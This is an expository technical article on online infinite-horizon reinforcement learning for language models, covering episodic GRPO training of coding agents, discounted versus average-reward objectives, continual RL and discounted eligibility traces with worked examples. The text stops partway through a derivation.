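# Online infinite-horizon reinforcement learning for language models: learning from experience without episode boundaries

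## What an episode does in fine-tuning, and what a deployed model has instead

In online infinite-horizon reinforcement learning, a model acts in one unending stream of experience and keeps changing its weights according to the rewards it receives. A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and its weights are the billions of numbers that determine how likely each next token is. Developers of large language models normally adjust these weights in stages instead, then stop and release the result.

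*From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) describes the usual order of training: pre-training on web text, then a middle stage on better text and worked reasoning, and finally reinforcement learning. In this last stage, the model attempts tasks, and a training program shifts the weights towards whatever the model did in the attempts that scored well. According to Lambert, reinforcement learning now uses more computing power, on balance, than pre-training, and runs across about a million practice environments. It proceeds in episodes, which are attempts with a start, an end and a reset. Rewards that come after the reset don't count for anything the model did in the attempt.

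### A coding assistant as a reinforcement learner

*Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova et al., 2025) trained a 72-billion-parameter open model to repair software. The model receives a bug report and a copy of a code repository. It then types commands to search files, edit them and run programs, and reads the output. Each command is an action, and each output is an observation. The model can't see the machine's full state, so it has to choose its next command from the history of commands and observations so far.

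The policy is the rule by which the model makes that choice, and the weights, written θ, determine it. Since the model writes a command token by token, the probability of action $a_t$ after history $h_t$ is a product over the tokens in the command:

$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t) = \prod_{k} \pi_\theta(a_{t,k} \mid h_t, a_{t,<k})$$

The definition of an action is partly a matter of convenience. Wolfe's online overview of the field describes two common conventions, treating each token as an action or treating the whole response as a single action with a single reward. A command in a coding session is between these two in size. The choice of convention matters less when only the final result earns a reward, because the logarithm of the product above is a sum over tokens, so every token gets the same credit either way.

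A reward is a number that follows an action, and the return is the total of the rewards from some step $t$ onwards:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, shrinks a reward for each step it lies in the future. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that fine-tuning from human feedback almost always sets γ to 1, because the score applies to the finished answer as a whole, but that discounting may become relevant again for agents that take many distinct steps. For the coding assistant, the sum of rewards is just the final reward, since every earlier reward is zero. The model receives 1 if its repair passes the tests and 0 if it does not.

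### One round of episodic fine-tuning

In Golubev and colleagues' setup, a round begins when the training program draws one of 7,249 bug reports and creates a sandbox (an isolated, disposable computer environment) from a snapshot of the repository. The current model makes ten separate attempts at each problem. An attempt ends when the model issues a "submit" command or runs out of turns.

*Li$^{2}$SAO* (2026) describes how attempts are scored when training a similar agent. The scoring program opens a fresh container, returns the repository to its original commit, applies the model's changes, restores the protected test files, and then runs the tests. The reward is 1 only if the tests that used to fail now pass and the ones that used to pass still do. If the sandbox failed to start, the program discards the attempt instead of counting it as a failure.

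Next comes the comparison. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems, judges each attempt against the others at the same problem. For attempt $i$ with reward $r_i$ in a group of $G$ attempts, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Suppose three of the ten attempts pass. The mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation about 0.46, so each successful attempt gets an advantage of about +1.53 and each failed one about −0.65. The training program multiplies each attempt's advantage by the gradient of the log-probability of the tokens the model wrote (the score) and uses the result to update the weights. This makes tokens from the successful attempts more likely and tokens from the failed ones less likely. A clipping rule limits how much one batch can change the policy.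 If all ten attempts pass or all ten fail, every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal, so Golubev and colleagues drop such groups.

The method assigns credit coarsely. Every token in a successful attempt gets the same advantage of +1.53, even tokens that belong to a wrong turn, and a good idea in a failed attempt is penalized along with the edit that made the attempt fail. This is tolerable because training uses many samples. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question, and over many problems the useless steps should appear in both successes and failures, so the credit and penalties they receive should tend to cancel.

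The attempts also have to come from the policy the program is updating, or from one very close to it, because the gradient is an average over what the current policy would do. Such data are called on-policy. In practice, Lambert explains, generation and updating often run on separate machines, and the data are usually slightly stale.

Then the program discards the sandboxes and draws the next problem. *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this setup and teardown as a burden that many other kinds of reinforcement learning don't have. It was worthwhile for Golubev and colleagues, whose model solved 11% of a standard set of repair problems at first, 20% after a preliminary stage of imitating its own successes, and 39% after reinforcement learning.

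After the last round of fine-tuning, the developer fixes the weights, a practice that Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) call "train-then-fix" in *Position*. Anthropic, for example, states in its documentation that it does not change the weights of a released model and that it gives updated versions a new name.

### What the episode supplies

Episodes give the training program several things that are easy to take for granted:

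- A complete return. Once the model submits, nothing that happens later can alter the result, so the program knows the full return before it touches the weights.
- A reset. If the model deletes a directory or corrupts a configuration file, the damage disappears with the sandbox.
- Several attempts at the same starting point. The group average in GRPO means something only because all ten attempts faced the same bug in the same repository. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) takes this further: its method restores the repository at a step partway through an attempt, tries a different command there, plays the attempt out to the end, and uses the difference between the two final results to judge the original command.
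- A moment to clear the credit record. Some algorithms keep an eligibility trace, a fading record of earlier choices that a new reward may still affect. Between episodes they can simply empty it.
- A fixed version to test. Strictly, this comes from the end of training and not from the end of any one episode. But bounded training on bounded tasks leaves behind one set of weights, and an evaluator can run it on fresh tasks as often as necessary.

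Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, measured the effect of resets alone, though on simulated robots rather than language models. They removed resets from five standard tasks, then added random resets with a small probability at each step. With random resets, the final performance of SAC, a widely used algorithm, improved by 150% on a four-legged walking task and by almost 1,400% on a swimming task. On a task of pushing an object to a target, no algorithm's result changed by more than about 2%. The comparison uses the best of three reset frequencies, which somewhat overstates the benefit of resets, but the larger differences are far too big to be explained by that choice.

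Those gaps had two different causes. A humanoid robot that was supposed to stand up stayed stuck near the floor for long stretches, where a reset would have freed it. One of the swimmer's angles had no limit and reached −50 radians, so the learner kept getting readings unlike any it had seen. When Wan and colleagues wrapped the angle into a single turn, three of the four algorithms improved several times over without any resets. A coding assistant might similarly get stuck in a codebase that it has itself tangled, or face one that keeps growing in unfamiliar ways, but this is only an analogy, and the robot percentages should not be applied to coding assistants.

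### The same assistant after months with one user

Suppose the assistant now works for one developer in one repository for six months, and its weights continue to update. In February it decides to keep all the program's settings in one shared file, and the developer accepts the change. In March two new features conflict over that file. The assistant spends an afternoon resolving the conflict, and the developer, by now annoyed, reverts half of the work.

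The February decision has no complete return, because acceptance was one reward, the reversal in March was another, and more may follow in May. Nobody restores the repository to its February state, so the assistant has to work with the consequences. Ten copies of the assistant can't go back to try separate settings files either. Behdin and colleagues build this constraint into their formal model of deployment, in which an agent can never face exactly the same history twice. GRPO would therefore have a group of one, where the mean equals the only reward and the advantage is always zero.

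The learning algorithm also has to determine which earlier choices to penalize for the reversal in March. It could penalize the settings file, the afternoon's edits or any of the hundreds of commands in between, and without an episode boundary there is no cutoff that excludes older choices. The weights also keep changing during testing, so a tester who finishes examining the February weights in March has results for an outdated model.

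The assistant instead has a deployment stream of requests, its own actions, and the developer's reactions to them. This stream contains a kind of reward, such as the rate at which programmers accept an assistant's suggestions, an example given by Behdin and colleagues. They argue that there is little justification for ignoring such a signal when a system keeps receiving it and the world is too large for any finite training phase to cover. The signal is weaker than a test suite, since a developer in a hurry may accept a bad change. The order of the stream is also awkward. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski et al., 2026) observes that successive experiences resemble one another and that the learner cannot return to earlier situations at will, whereas an episodic trainer can shuffle its problems. The paper also sees an advantage in continuity.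 A reset would have destroyed the link between the February decision and the March clash.

Meinert and colleagues offer a sensible test of whether a boundary matters. It does if the acting or learning system relies on it as a signal, or if it comes with a reset that restores the starting state, allows repeated sampling or wipes out consequences. The end of a chat session doesn't meet this test by itself, because closing the window does none of this to the repository. But if the learning program stops counting rewards whenever a session closes, it creates an episode and can no longer learn anything about February from the March clash.

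### Online, streaming, continuing, continual

These four words are used almost interchangeably, and "online" is the most confusing because it has two meanings. In papers on language models it usually describes where the training data come from. *DeepSeekMath* calls sampling online when the answers come from the current policy, and offline when they come from the initial model. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) treats the distinction as a matter of degree, set by how many weight updates pass before the model that generates the answers receives the latest weights. That number is one for online training and 5 to 100 for "semi-online" training, while in offline training the generating model is never updated. GRPO is online in this sense, but the model it produces still stops learning when it is released.

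In the other sense, the one that matters for a deployed learner, the weights change from new experience while the model goes on acting. Meinert and colleagues use a broader definition that also includes changes to memory, so an assistant that keeps a file of notes about its user would qualify even if its weights never changed.

Streaming learning is the strict form of online learning. Elsayed, Lupu and colleagues (2024), in *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works*, define it as learning from each interaction as it arrives, without storing any. *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026) describes this as a batch size of one. An assistant that stored each day's interactions and trained on them overnight, while still serving its user, would be online but not streaming. Streaming learning can still involve episodes. Elsayed and colleagues'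 algorithms learned Atari games one step at a time, but the games still ended and restarted.

In a continuing task, the interaction does not break into episodes and, as Wan and colleagues stress, all the rewards matter. The term "continuing" describes the task rather than the learner, so a model with frozen weights can work on a continuing task. A coding assistant that serves one repository for months already does.

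*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) defines a problem as continual if the best agents for it never stop learning. Behdin and colleagues point out that episodic problems can qualify. An example would be a series of self-contained coding exercises, with a full reset after each, in a language whose libraries change every month. A continuing task may not qualify if its environment stays the same and the learner can find the best policy and stop there. The definition treats an agent as any rule that maps histories to actions, without mentioning weights, so it does not in principle exclude a frozen model with a growing memory. The case for changing the weights therefore needs a separate argument.

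Online infinite-horizon learning combines an online learner with a continuing task. Streaming is one way to do this, and a continual problem is the main reason to want it. Meinert and colleagues cite a small working example outside language models, PT-DQN, an agent that learned through one uninterrupted run in a simulated world while the rewards changed on a schedule it was not given. Frequent retraining on logs falls between that and ordinary fine-tuning. For example, Behdin and colleagues report that the code-completion system Cursor Tab goes from deployment to fresh training data in 1.5 to 2 hours.

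| | Episodic fine-tuning | Frequent retraining on logs | Online infinite-horizon learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | Practice tasks in sandboxes | Records of real use | The live deployment stream |
| When the weights change | Before release | Between releases | While the model goes on acting |
| Reset | After every attempt | None for the user; the trainer cuts the log into pieces | None |
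| Rewards that count for an action | Those before the attempt ends | Those inside the same piece of log | All later ones |
| Tries at the same situation | Several | Usually one | One |
| What a tester can examine | The released weights | Each release, until the next | A snapshot that the next update replaces |
| Example | Golubev and colleagues' repair agent | Cursor Tab | PT-DQN, in a small simulated world |

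If a deployed model's return counts all later rewards without discounting (γ = 1), it can grow without limit because there is no last step. Two policies of very different quality may then both have an infinite total. Whatever its method, the learner needs another quantity to maximise, either a discounted sum or the average reward per step.

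## What to maximise when experience never ends

Suppose a developer accepts 90% of the changes one coding assistant proposes and 60% of another's, and each accepted change earns a reward of 1. After 1,000 changes, the totals are about 900 and 600, so the first assistant is clearly better. Over an endless stream of changes, both totals are infinite and can't be used to compare the assistants. Discounting later rewards and averaging the reward per change are two closely related ways to get finite scores.

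### Discounted return and average reward

The discounted return is the sum introduced earlier, $G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \cdots$, now with no last term and with γ below 1. The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1−γ), so if no reward is larger than $R$, the return can't exceed $R/(1-\gamma)$. The value of a state, $v_\pi^\gamma(s)$, is the expected discounted return from starting in state $s$ and following policy π. A state is a full description of the current situation.

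The average reward is the long-run reward per step:

$$\bar r(\pi) = \lim_{T\to\infty} \frac{1}{T}\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[r_1 + \cdots + r_T\right] = \sum_s d_\pi(s)\, r_\pi(s)$$

Here $r_\pi(s)$ is the expected reward for one step in state $s$, and $d_\pi(s)$ is the fraction of time the policy spends there in the long run. Under fairly mild conditions, these fractions don't depend on the starting state. The two assistants have average rewards of 0.9 and 0.6.

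A short argument connects the two quantities. Pick a random moment in a policy's long run. The chance of finding it in state $s$ is $d_\pi(s)$, and one step later the chance is still $d_\pi(s)$, because long-run fractions don't change from one step to the next. The expected reward is then $\bar r(\pi)$ at every future step, and discounting those equal amounts gives

$$\sum_s d_\pi(s)\, v_\pi^\gamma(s) = \bar r(\pi)\,(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \cdots) = \frac{\bar r(\pi)}{1-\gamma}$$

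With γ = 0.99 the two assistants score 90 and 60, and with γ = 0.9 they score 9 and 6. The ranking is the same for every γ because the discount factor only changes the scale once values are averaged over the states a policy visits.

### Why discounting may not define a best policy

*Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff et al., 2019) uses this identity to argue against discounting in continuing tasks. A policy is usually called optimal if it has the highest discounted value in every state. Such a policy exists if the learner can store a separate choice for each state. A neural network can't, because it shares its weights across far more states than it can treat separately. An update that improves a coding assistant's Python may make its Rust worse. The old weights then have the higher value in some states and the new weights in others, and the definition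 gives no way to choose between them. The best policy the network can represent is therefore undefined until someone decides how much each state counts.

Counting only the starting states would give too much importance to states the agent may never visit again. Weighting states by how often the policy visits them avoids this, but by the identity above it is the same as maximising average reward. Naik and colleagues accept that some other fixed weighting would also give a proper objective, but they regard that as a different problem because the learner would have to be given the weights as well as the rewards. Their title therefore slightly overstates their argument, which rules out the usual definition of discounted optimality but not every objective that contains γ.

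A discounted algorithm does not always maximise average reward. Naik and colleagues show this with a task that has a single choice: going left gives a reward of 1 immediately, and going right gives a reward of 2 after a delay. Suppose both routes take five steps to return to the choice, with the 1 received on the first step and the 2 on the fifth. The average rewards are 0.2 and 0.4, so right is better. But an algorithm that compares discounted values at the choice will go left whenever 2γ⁴ < 1, which means γ below about 0.84. The identity still holds because it averages discounted values over all five states on each route, including the one just before the reward of 2, whereas the algorithm compares them only at the state where it has to choose.

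Raising γ fixes this example. Any finite task of this kind has a critical γ above which the policy that is optimal for discounted reward also maximises average reward. But this threshold depends on how long actions take to have consequences, which the learner doesn't know beforehand. Most algorithms that learn discounted values also become less stable as γ approaches 1.

Setting γ too low can make it optimal never to reach the goal. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) gives an example with six positions in a row and a goal at the far end. The five steps to the goal cost 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, after which costs stop, while staying away costs 1 per step forever. With γ = 0.9, staying away has a discounted cost of 10 and walking to the goal about 11.4, so the optimal policy stays away. With γ = 0.95, the costs are 20 and 13.1, so the optimal policy walks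 to the goal. A coding assistant would be making the same calculation if it kept patching around a bad settings file because the proper repair takes a week.

Average reward also has some experimental support. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) trained agents through one uninterrupted lifetime on tasks specified in formal logic, and its average-reward method was more effective than methods based on discounting. However, the agent could get from any state to any other in those environments, which a deployed assistant can't count on.

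An algorithm that maximises average reward can still use a discount factor γ as a tuning parameter. The trace decay β, which trades bias against variance when assigning credit, is also a setting of the algorithm rather than part of the goal.

### How far ahead a discount factor reaches

The sum of the weights, 1/(1−γ), is called the effective horizon. When γ is close to 1, rewards within that many steps carry about 63% of the total weight. *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (Osband and Van Roy, 2016) describes a discounted problem as quite similar to one that ends after on the order of 1/(1−γ) steps.

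For a language model, the horizon depends on what counts as a step. A γ of 0.99 sounds patient, but if each token is a step, its effective horizon is 100 tokens, or about a paragraph. After a 500-token turn the remaining weight is 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007, so the user's reaction to the turn hardly affects how the model learns to begin it. Giving the next turn a weight of 0.9 requires γ = 0.9^(1/500) ≈ 0.99979. Even that is far too low to connect the February settings file with the March conflict. If the assistant writes 1,000 such turns in between, the conflict lies 500,000 tokens away:

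| γ per token | Effective horizon | Weight after 500 tokens | Weight after 500,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 tokens | 0.007 | about 10⁻²¹⁸² |
| 0.99979 | about 4,750 tokens | 0.9 | about 10⁻⁴⁶ |
| 0.9999986 | about 720,000 tokens | 0.999 | 0.5 |

Discounting per turn gives more manageable numbers. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) does this for models that call tools, summing the rewards from the current turn to the last and applying one factor of γ per turn. *Kevin* (2025) trained a model to write and refine programs for graphics processors, and credited each turn with the discounted scores of the later versions. Over eight turns, γ = 0.4 scaled best, although the resulting model's first attempts were weaker than those of some alternatives. This γ gives an effective horizon of only 1.7 turns, but each refinement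 received its own score, so useful feedback came soon. The right horizon for months of work with one user is probably much longer, and a longer horizon also makes slow and indirect ways of earning reward worthwhile.

### Why most language-model training uses γ = 1

Ordinary fine-tuning rarely discounts rewards. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, point out that discounting is unnecessary because responses have finite length. *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025) adds that omitting it avoids penalising long answers relative to short ones. With γ = 0.999 and a single reward of 1 at the end, a correct answer of 2,000 tokens would be worth about 0.14 at its first token, compared with 0.82 for a correct answer of 200 tokens.

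The length penalty also affects how a model reasons. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to reason at length and varied the discount on its reward for correct answers. With a lower γ, the model quickly abandoned approaches that did not seem to lead immediately to a correct answer. For a penalty on repeated text, however, a low γ worked better, because it concentrated the penalty on the repeated tokens. The training program therefore used a separate discount factor for each type of reward.

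Theory has only recently started to catch up with this practice, since most convergence proofs assume γ < 1. Li, Tsu and colleagues (2026), in *Fibration Policy Optimization*, examine the trust region, a limit on how far one update may move the policy, in its classical form from Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO). TRPO guarantees that an update won't make the policy worse if the change in its action probabilities stays within a radius of

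$$\delta = \frac{1-\gamma}{8\gamma}$$

This radius is about 0.014 for γ = 0.9 and 0.0013 for γ = 0.99. At γ = 1 it is zero, so the guarantee allows no update. GRPO and similar methods still work because they replace the radius with a limit that the developer tunes, which keeps the idea of a trust region but gives up this guarantee.

Lee and Ryu (2025), in *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs*, derive a policy gradient for γ = 1. They allow the process to run forever but assume that the expected totals of positive and negative rewards are both finite. Any state the process keeps returning to must then give zero reward on average, since otherwise the total would grow without limit. All the reward comes from transient states, which the process visits only a finite number of times. The gradient is based on the expected number of visits to these states.

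Lee and Ryu also find that a tiny change in a policy can make its value jump. Suppose that staying in a state gives a reward of 0 and leaving gives a reward of −1. A policy that never leaves has a value of 0, but a policy with even a one-in-a-million chance of leaving at each step eventually leaves, so its value is −1. Language models avoid this jump because their output layer gives every token a probability above zero. For policies of this kind, Lee and Ryu prove that natural policy gradient, a version of policy gradient that rescales each update, converges. After $k$ updates with a constant step size, the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/$k$.

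The proof covers only small problems in which the learner stores a separate entry for each state and action, but its main assumption matters more here. Lee and Ryu note that fine-tuning satisfies this assumption naturally, because the reward arrives once at the end. A deployed assistant that keeps earning acceptances violates it, because it keeps returning to situations that give reward. The γ = 1 theory therefore applies only to tasks whose rewards run out, even though the process never ends.

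### Discounting as uncertainty about the end

There is a better reason to discount than keeping a sum finite: the interaction may really end, at a time nobody knows. Mandal, Radanović and colleagues (2023), in *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths*, make this precise. If an episode has a random length $H$, the reward at step $h$ counts only if the episode lasts that long, so

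$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h\right] = \sum_{h=1}^{\infty} P(H \ge h)\; \mathbb{E}[r_h]$$

The right-hand side is an infinite-horizon sum with the discount $\gamma(h) = P(H \ge h)$. If the developer has a 1% chance of dropping the assistant after each turn, the weights are 1, 0.99, 0.99², and so on. This is ordinary discounting with γ = 0.99, and the assistant stays for 100 turns on average. Mandal and colleagues prove that, as long as the weights never increase, a bound on regret (the reward an algorithm loses compared with the best policy) carries over from the random-length problem to the discounted one, and vice versa.

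Real users probably don't leave at a constant rate. Many try a tool once, while those who stay for a month may stay for years. The weights then fall quickly at first and slowly later, and the best policy may have to change with how long the user has already stayed. The equivalence also requires the weights to have a finite sum, which means a finite expected length. This rules out hyperbolic discounting, with weights of 1/(1+h), but allows weights of 1/hᵖ for any p above 1.

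More importantly for a deployed model, the equivalence assumes that the learner's actions don't affect when the episode ends. But a developer may stop using the assistant because it broke the build. Including that departure in γ would treat it as random, when the learner should count the lost rewards as a consequence of its action.

### When the best agent never stops learning

So far the objective has compared fixed policies, but an online learner changes its policy as it goes. The formal version of the definition by Abel and colleagues, in which the best agents never stop learning, starts from a set of fixed behaviours, called a basis. For a language model, the natural basis is the set of all possible settings of its weights. An agent learns by switching between members of the basis as experience arrives, and it stops learning if from some point on it behaves like one member forever. Given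 an environment $e$, a performance measure $v$ and a set of available agents Λ, the best agents are

$$\Lambda^* = \arg\max_{\lambda \in \Lambda} v(\lambda, e)$$

A problem is continual reinforcement learning if none of these best agents ever settles on a member of the basis, so no single setting of the weights is optimal. The measure $v$ can be average reward or discounted return, so the definition doesn't determine which one to maximise.

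Abel and colleagues illustrate their definition of continual reinforcement learning with ten small worlds that have the same layout of states but differ in their rewards and in where actions lead. At each step, the world has a 0.001 chance of changing without notice. Over 250 runs, a learner with a constant step size earned a higher average reward than one whose step size shrank to zero, a result they call unsurprising. The choice of basis is more contentious, because the same problem may no longer count as continual under a different one. Abel and colleagues reply that limits on memory and computing power constrain the choice in practice.

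### What happens when there is no way back

Average reward also depends on an assumption about the environment, as Osband and Van Roy show with their "heaven and hell" example. The agent chooses once between two doors, one leading to a reward of 1 at every step forever and the other to a reward of 0 at every step forever. It has no information about which is which, so its average reward is 1 or 0 by luck, and no algorithm can have an expected regret below $T/2$ after $T$ steps. To prove better regret bounds, theorists assume that the environment is at least weakly communicating, which means that, apart from states that every policy eventually leaves for good, the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy.

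Deployment breaks this assumption. Behdin and colleagues list irreversible failures, shutdowns and users who leave permanently. If the coding assistant deletes the only copy of a database and the developer cancels the subscription, the average reward from then on is zero whatever the assistant does next. Average reward can also understate harm. If the developer stays, a one-off loss of 1,000 contributes only 1,000/$T$ to the average after $T$ steps, which approaches zero as $T$ grows. *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs* (2026) extends the mathematics to environments where the long-run result depends on the starting state, by tracking transient and recurrent states separately. This makes the objective usable in those environments, but the score still depends partly on luck.

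*Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Elelimy, Szepesvari and colleagues, 2025) proposes dropping the assumption entirely. It models the environment as a history process, a function that maps the entire history and the latest action to probabilities for the next observation. The earlier point that a deployed agent never faces the same history twice comes from this model. The agent has to compress its history into its own state representation, and a learning rule selects its current policy. In a language model, the context window would be part of the representation, the weights would give the policy, and the update algorithm would be the learning rule.

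Without a way back, it makes little sense to compare an agent with what it could have earned from the beginning. Elelimy and colleagues compare it with what it could have done from the situations it actually reached. A deviation φ is a systematic change to the agent's policy, such as "use the February weights" or "ask before deleting anything". The deviation regret over $T$ steps is

$$\rho_T(\varphi) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[G_t^{(H)} \mid \varphi(\sigma), h_{t-1}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[G_t^{(H)} \mid \sigma, h_{t-1}\big]\Big)$$

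where $G_t^{(H)}$ is the discounted return over the next $H$ steps, σ is the agent's learning rule and $h_{t-1}$ is its actual history. A positive result means that the agent would have done better with the change. Behind the bad door no deviation earns anything, so an unlucky agent has no regret there.

The discount factor matters again in this setting, because the identity requires stable long-run fractions, which may not exist. Elelimy and colleagues give an example with two states. Staying gives a reward of 1 per step in the poor state and 2 in the rich one, and switching gives a reward of −10. With γ = 0.5, an agent in the poor state should stay, because staying returns 2 and switching returns −8. Switching becomes worthwhile only when γ exceeds 11/12, an effective horizon of 12 steps, so someone still has to decide how far ahead the agent should look.

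Elelimy and colleagues tested PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, on a simulated swimmer that was never reset. PPO learned for a while but failed in all ten runs within about 20 million steps. They saved copies of each network during training and tried them from later points in the same run. When an agent had failed, the best saved copy almost always earned more reward than the current network. Choosing the best copy afterwards biases the comparison towards a positive result, but the comparison still shows that the network could represent a better policy than the one it ended up with, which a falling average reward alone would not reveal.

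Deviation regret can't rank two agents that have reached different situations, as Elelimy and colleagues acknowledge, because one may have had an easy game to learn and the other a hard one. It is also difficult to estimate from a single stream of experience. Their estimator weights the rewards the agent received by how much more likely its actions would have been under the deviation, multiplying one ratio per step. If each step is a token and the deviation makes every token 1% more likely, the weight after 500 tokens is about 145. If every token is 1% less likely, the weight is about 0.007. The estimate eventually becomes accurate, but a language model would need an enormous amount of experience first.

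Deviation regret doesn't solve the problem of the deleted database either. The deviation "ask before deleting anything" scores better only during the $H$ steps up to the deletion, and the formula divides that difference by $T$. Over a long enough deployment, one irreversible mistake has almost no effect on deviation regret, just as it has almost none on average reward. A developer who wants to prevent such mistakes has to forbid them separately or add a penalty that doesn't shrink over time.

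## How a discounted eligibility trace assigns credit without an episode end

Raising a model's average reward requires estimating how a small change in each weight would affect that reward. The score-function method estimates the effect of every weight at once from a single run of experience, whereas testing one weight at a time would take billions of trials for a model with billions of weights. The eligibility trace, a discounted sum of past scores, extends this method to a run that never ends.

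### From one choice to a running sum

Suppose a model produces output $x$ with probability $p_\theta(x)$ and receives reward $r(x)$. The gradient of its expected reward is

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_x p_\theta(x)\, r(x) = \sum_x p_\theta(x)\, r(x)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta p_\theta(x)}{p_\theta(x)} = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)\big]$$

Multiplying and dividing by $p_\theta(x)$ turns the gradient into an average over outputs the model produces. The learner can therefore estimate the gradient by sampling an output and multiplying its reward by the score. *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation* (Baxter and Bartlett, 2011; first appeared in 2001) traces this idea to the 1960s.

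The probability of a sequence of actions and the environment's responses is the product of the policy's probabilities and the environment's. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because they don't depend on θ. The coding assistant therefore doesn't need a model of the compiler or the developer. The score of the whole sequence is the sum of the individual scores $g_t = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$, one for each action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same calculation for a language model, summing over the tokens of an answer.

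REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, can compute this with a running sum. After every action, the learner adds the new score to a vector $z$ with one entry per weight. It multiplies each reward by the current $z$, so a reward is credited only to the choices that came before it. When the episode ends, the learner resets $z$ to zero.

### Why the sum has to fade

Without an episode end, $z$ keeps every score since deployment. A reward for fixing a typo in June would multiply the scores of every command since January, even though nearly all of those commands had nothing to do with the typo.

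These irrelevant scores don't bias the estimate, because the expected score is zero after any history:

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid h)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid h) = \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid h) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

But they do add noise. Scores from different steps are uncorrelated, so their variances add. If each score has variance σ², the sum has variance $t\sigma^2$ after $t$ steps. After 10,000 commands, the sum's typical size is 100σ, while the one command that earned the reward contributes only about σ.

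Older methods dealt with this by clearing the sum whenever the process returned to some chosen state. Baxter and Bartlett object that such returns become rare in large problems, and that a learner that can't observe the full state may not recognise one. A deployed assistant never faces the same history twice, so it has no such state to wait for. Another option is to keep only the last $n$ scores, but this requires storing $n$ vectors, each as large as the model, so that the oldest can be subtracted. Discounting the sum requires storing only one such vector.

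This is the approach of GPOMDP, Baxter and Bartlett's algorithm, whose name abbreviates "gradient of a partially observable Markov decision process". With a trace decay β between 0 and 1, it computes

$$z_t = \beta z_{t-1} + g_t, \qquad \Delta_t = \Delta_{t-1} + \frac{1}{t}\left(r_t z_t - \Delta_{t-1}\right)$$

where $r_t$ is the reward that follows action $a_t$ and $\Delta_t$ is the running average of $r_t z_t$. The weights stay fixed until $\Delta_t$ is accurate enough to use as a gradient. Baxter, Bartlett and Weaver (2011), in *Experiments with Infinite-Horizon, Policy-Gradient Estimation*, the companion paper, also give an online version called OLPOMDP. It skips the averaging and changes the weights at every step:

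$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha\, r_t\, z_t$$

Here α is the step size, which sets how far one update moves the weights.

### A worked example with two weights

Suppose two weights of the coding assistant each control a yes-or-no choice. Weight 1 controls whether it puts settings in a shared file, and weight 2 controls whether it runs the tests before proposing a change. Both weights start at zero, and the probability of "yes" is $1/(1+e^{-w})$, which is 0.5 when $w = 0$. At that probability, choosing "yes" gives the weight a score of 0.5, and choosing "no" gives it a score of −0.5. Let β = 0.8 and α = 0.1.

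| Step | What the assistant does | New score (weight 1, weight 2) | Trace after the step | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Creates a shared settings file | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) | 0 |
| 2 | Skips the tests | (0, −0.5) | (0.4, −0.5) | 0 |
| 3 | Runs the tests | (0, 0.5) | (0.32, 0.1) | 1 |

When the developer accepts the change at step 3, weight 1 increases by 0.1 × 1 × 0.32 = 0.032 and weight 2 by 0.1 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.010. The probability of choosing a shared file next time rises from 0.5 to about 0.508. The assistant also becomes slightly more likely to run the tests, because it ran them more recently than it skipped them.

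With β = 0, only the latest action gets credit, so weight 1 stays the same and weight 2 moves by 0.05. With β = 1, the trace doesn't fade, so weight 1 would move by 0.05 and weight 2 would stay the same because its two opposite scores cancel.

Now suppose that steps 4 and 5 involve neither choice and another reward of 1 arrives at step 5. The trace on weight 1 is then 0.5 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.205, so the shared file gets a further 0.020 of credit, even if the second reward was for correcting a spelling mistake. The trace records how recent a choice was, not what caused the reward. Undeserved credit cancels only on average, over many occasions when the assistant sometimes creates a shared file and sometimes doesn't, but a deployed assistant may make that decision only once in a project.

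### The same update seen from the action

The trace looks backward: when a reward arrives, it distributes credit over earlier actions. The forward form instead starts from an action and adds up the rewards that follow it. Swapping the order of the two sums shows that the totals are equal:

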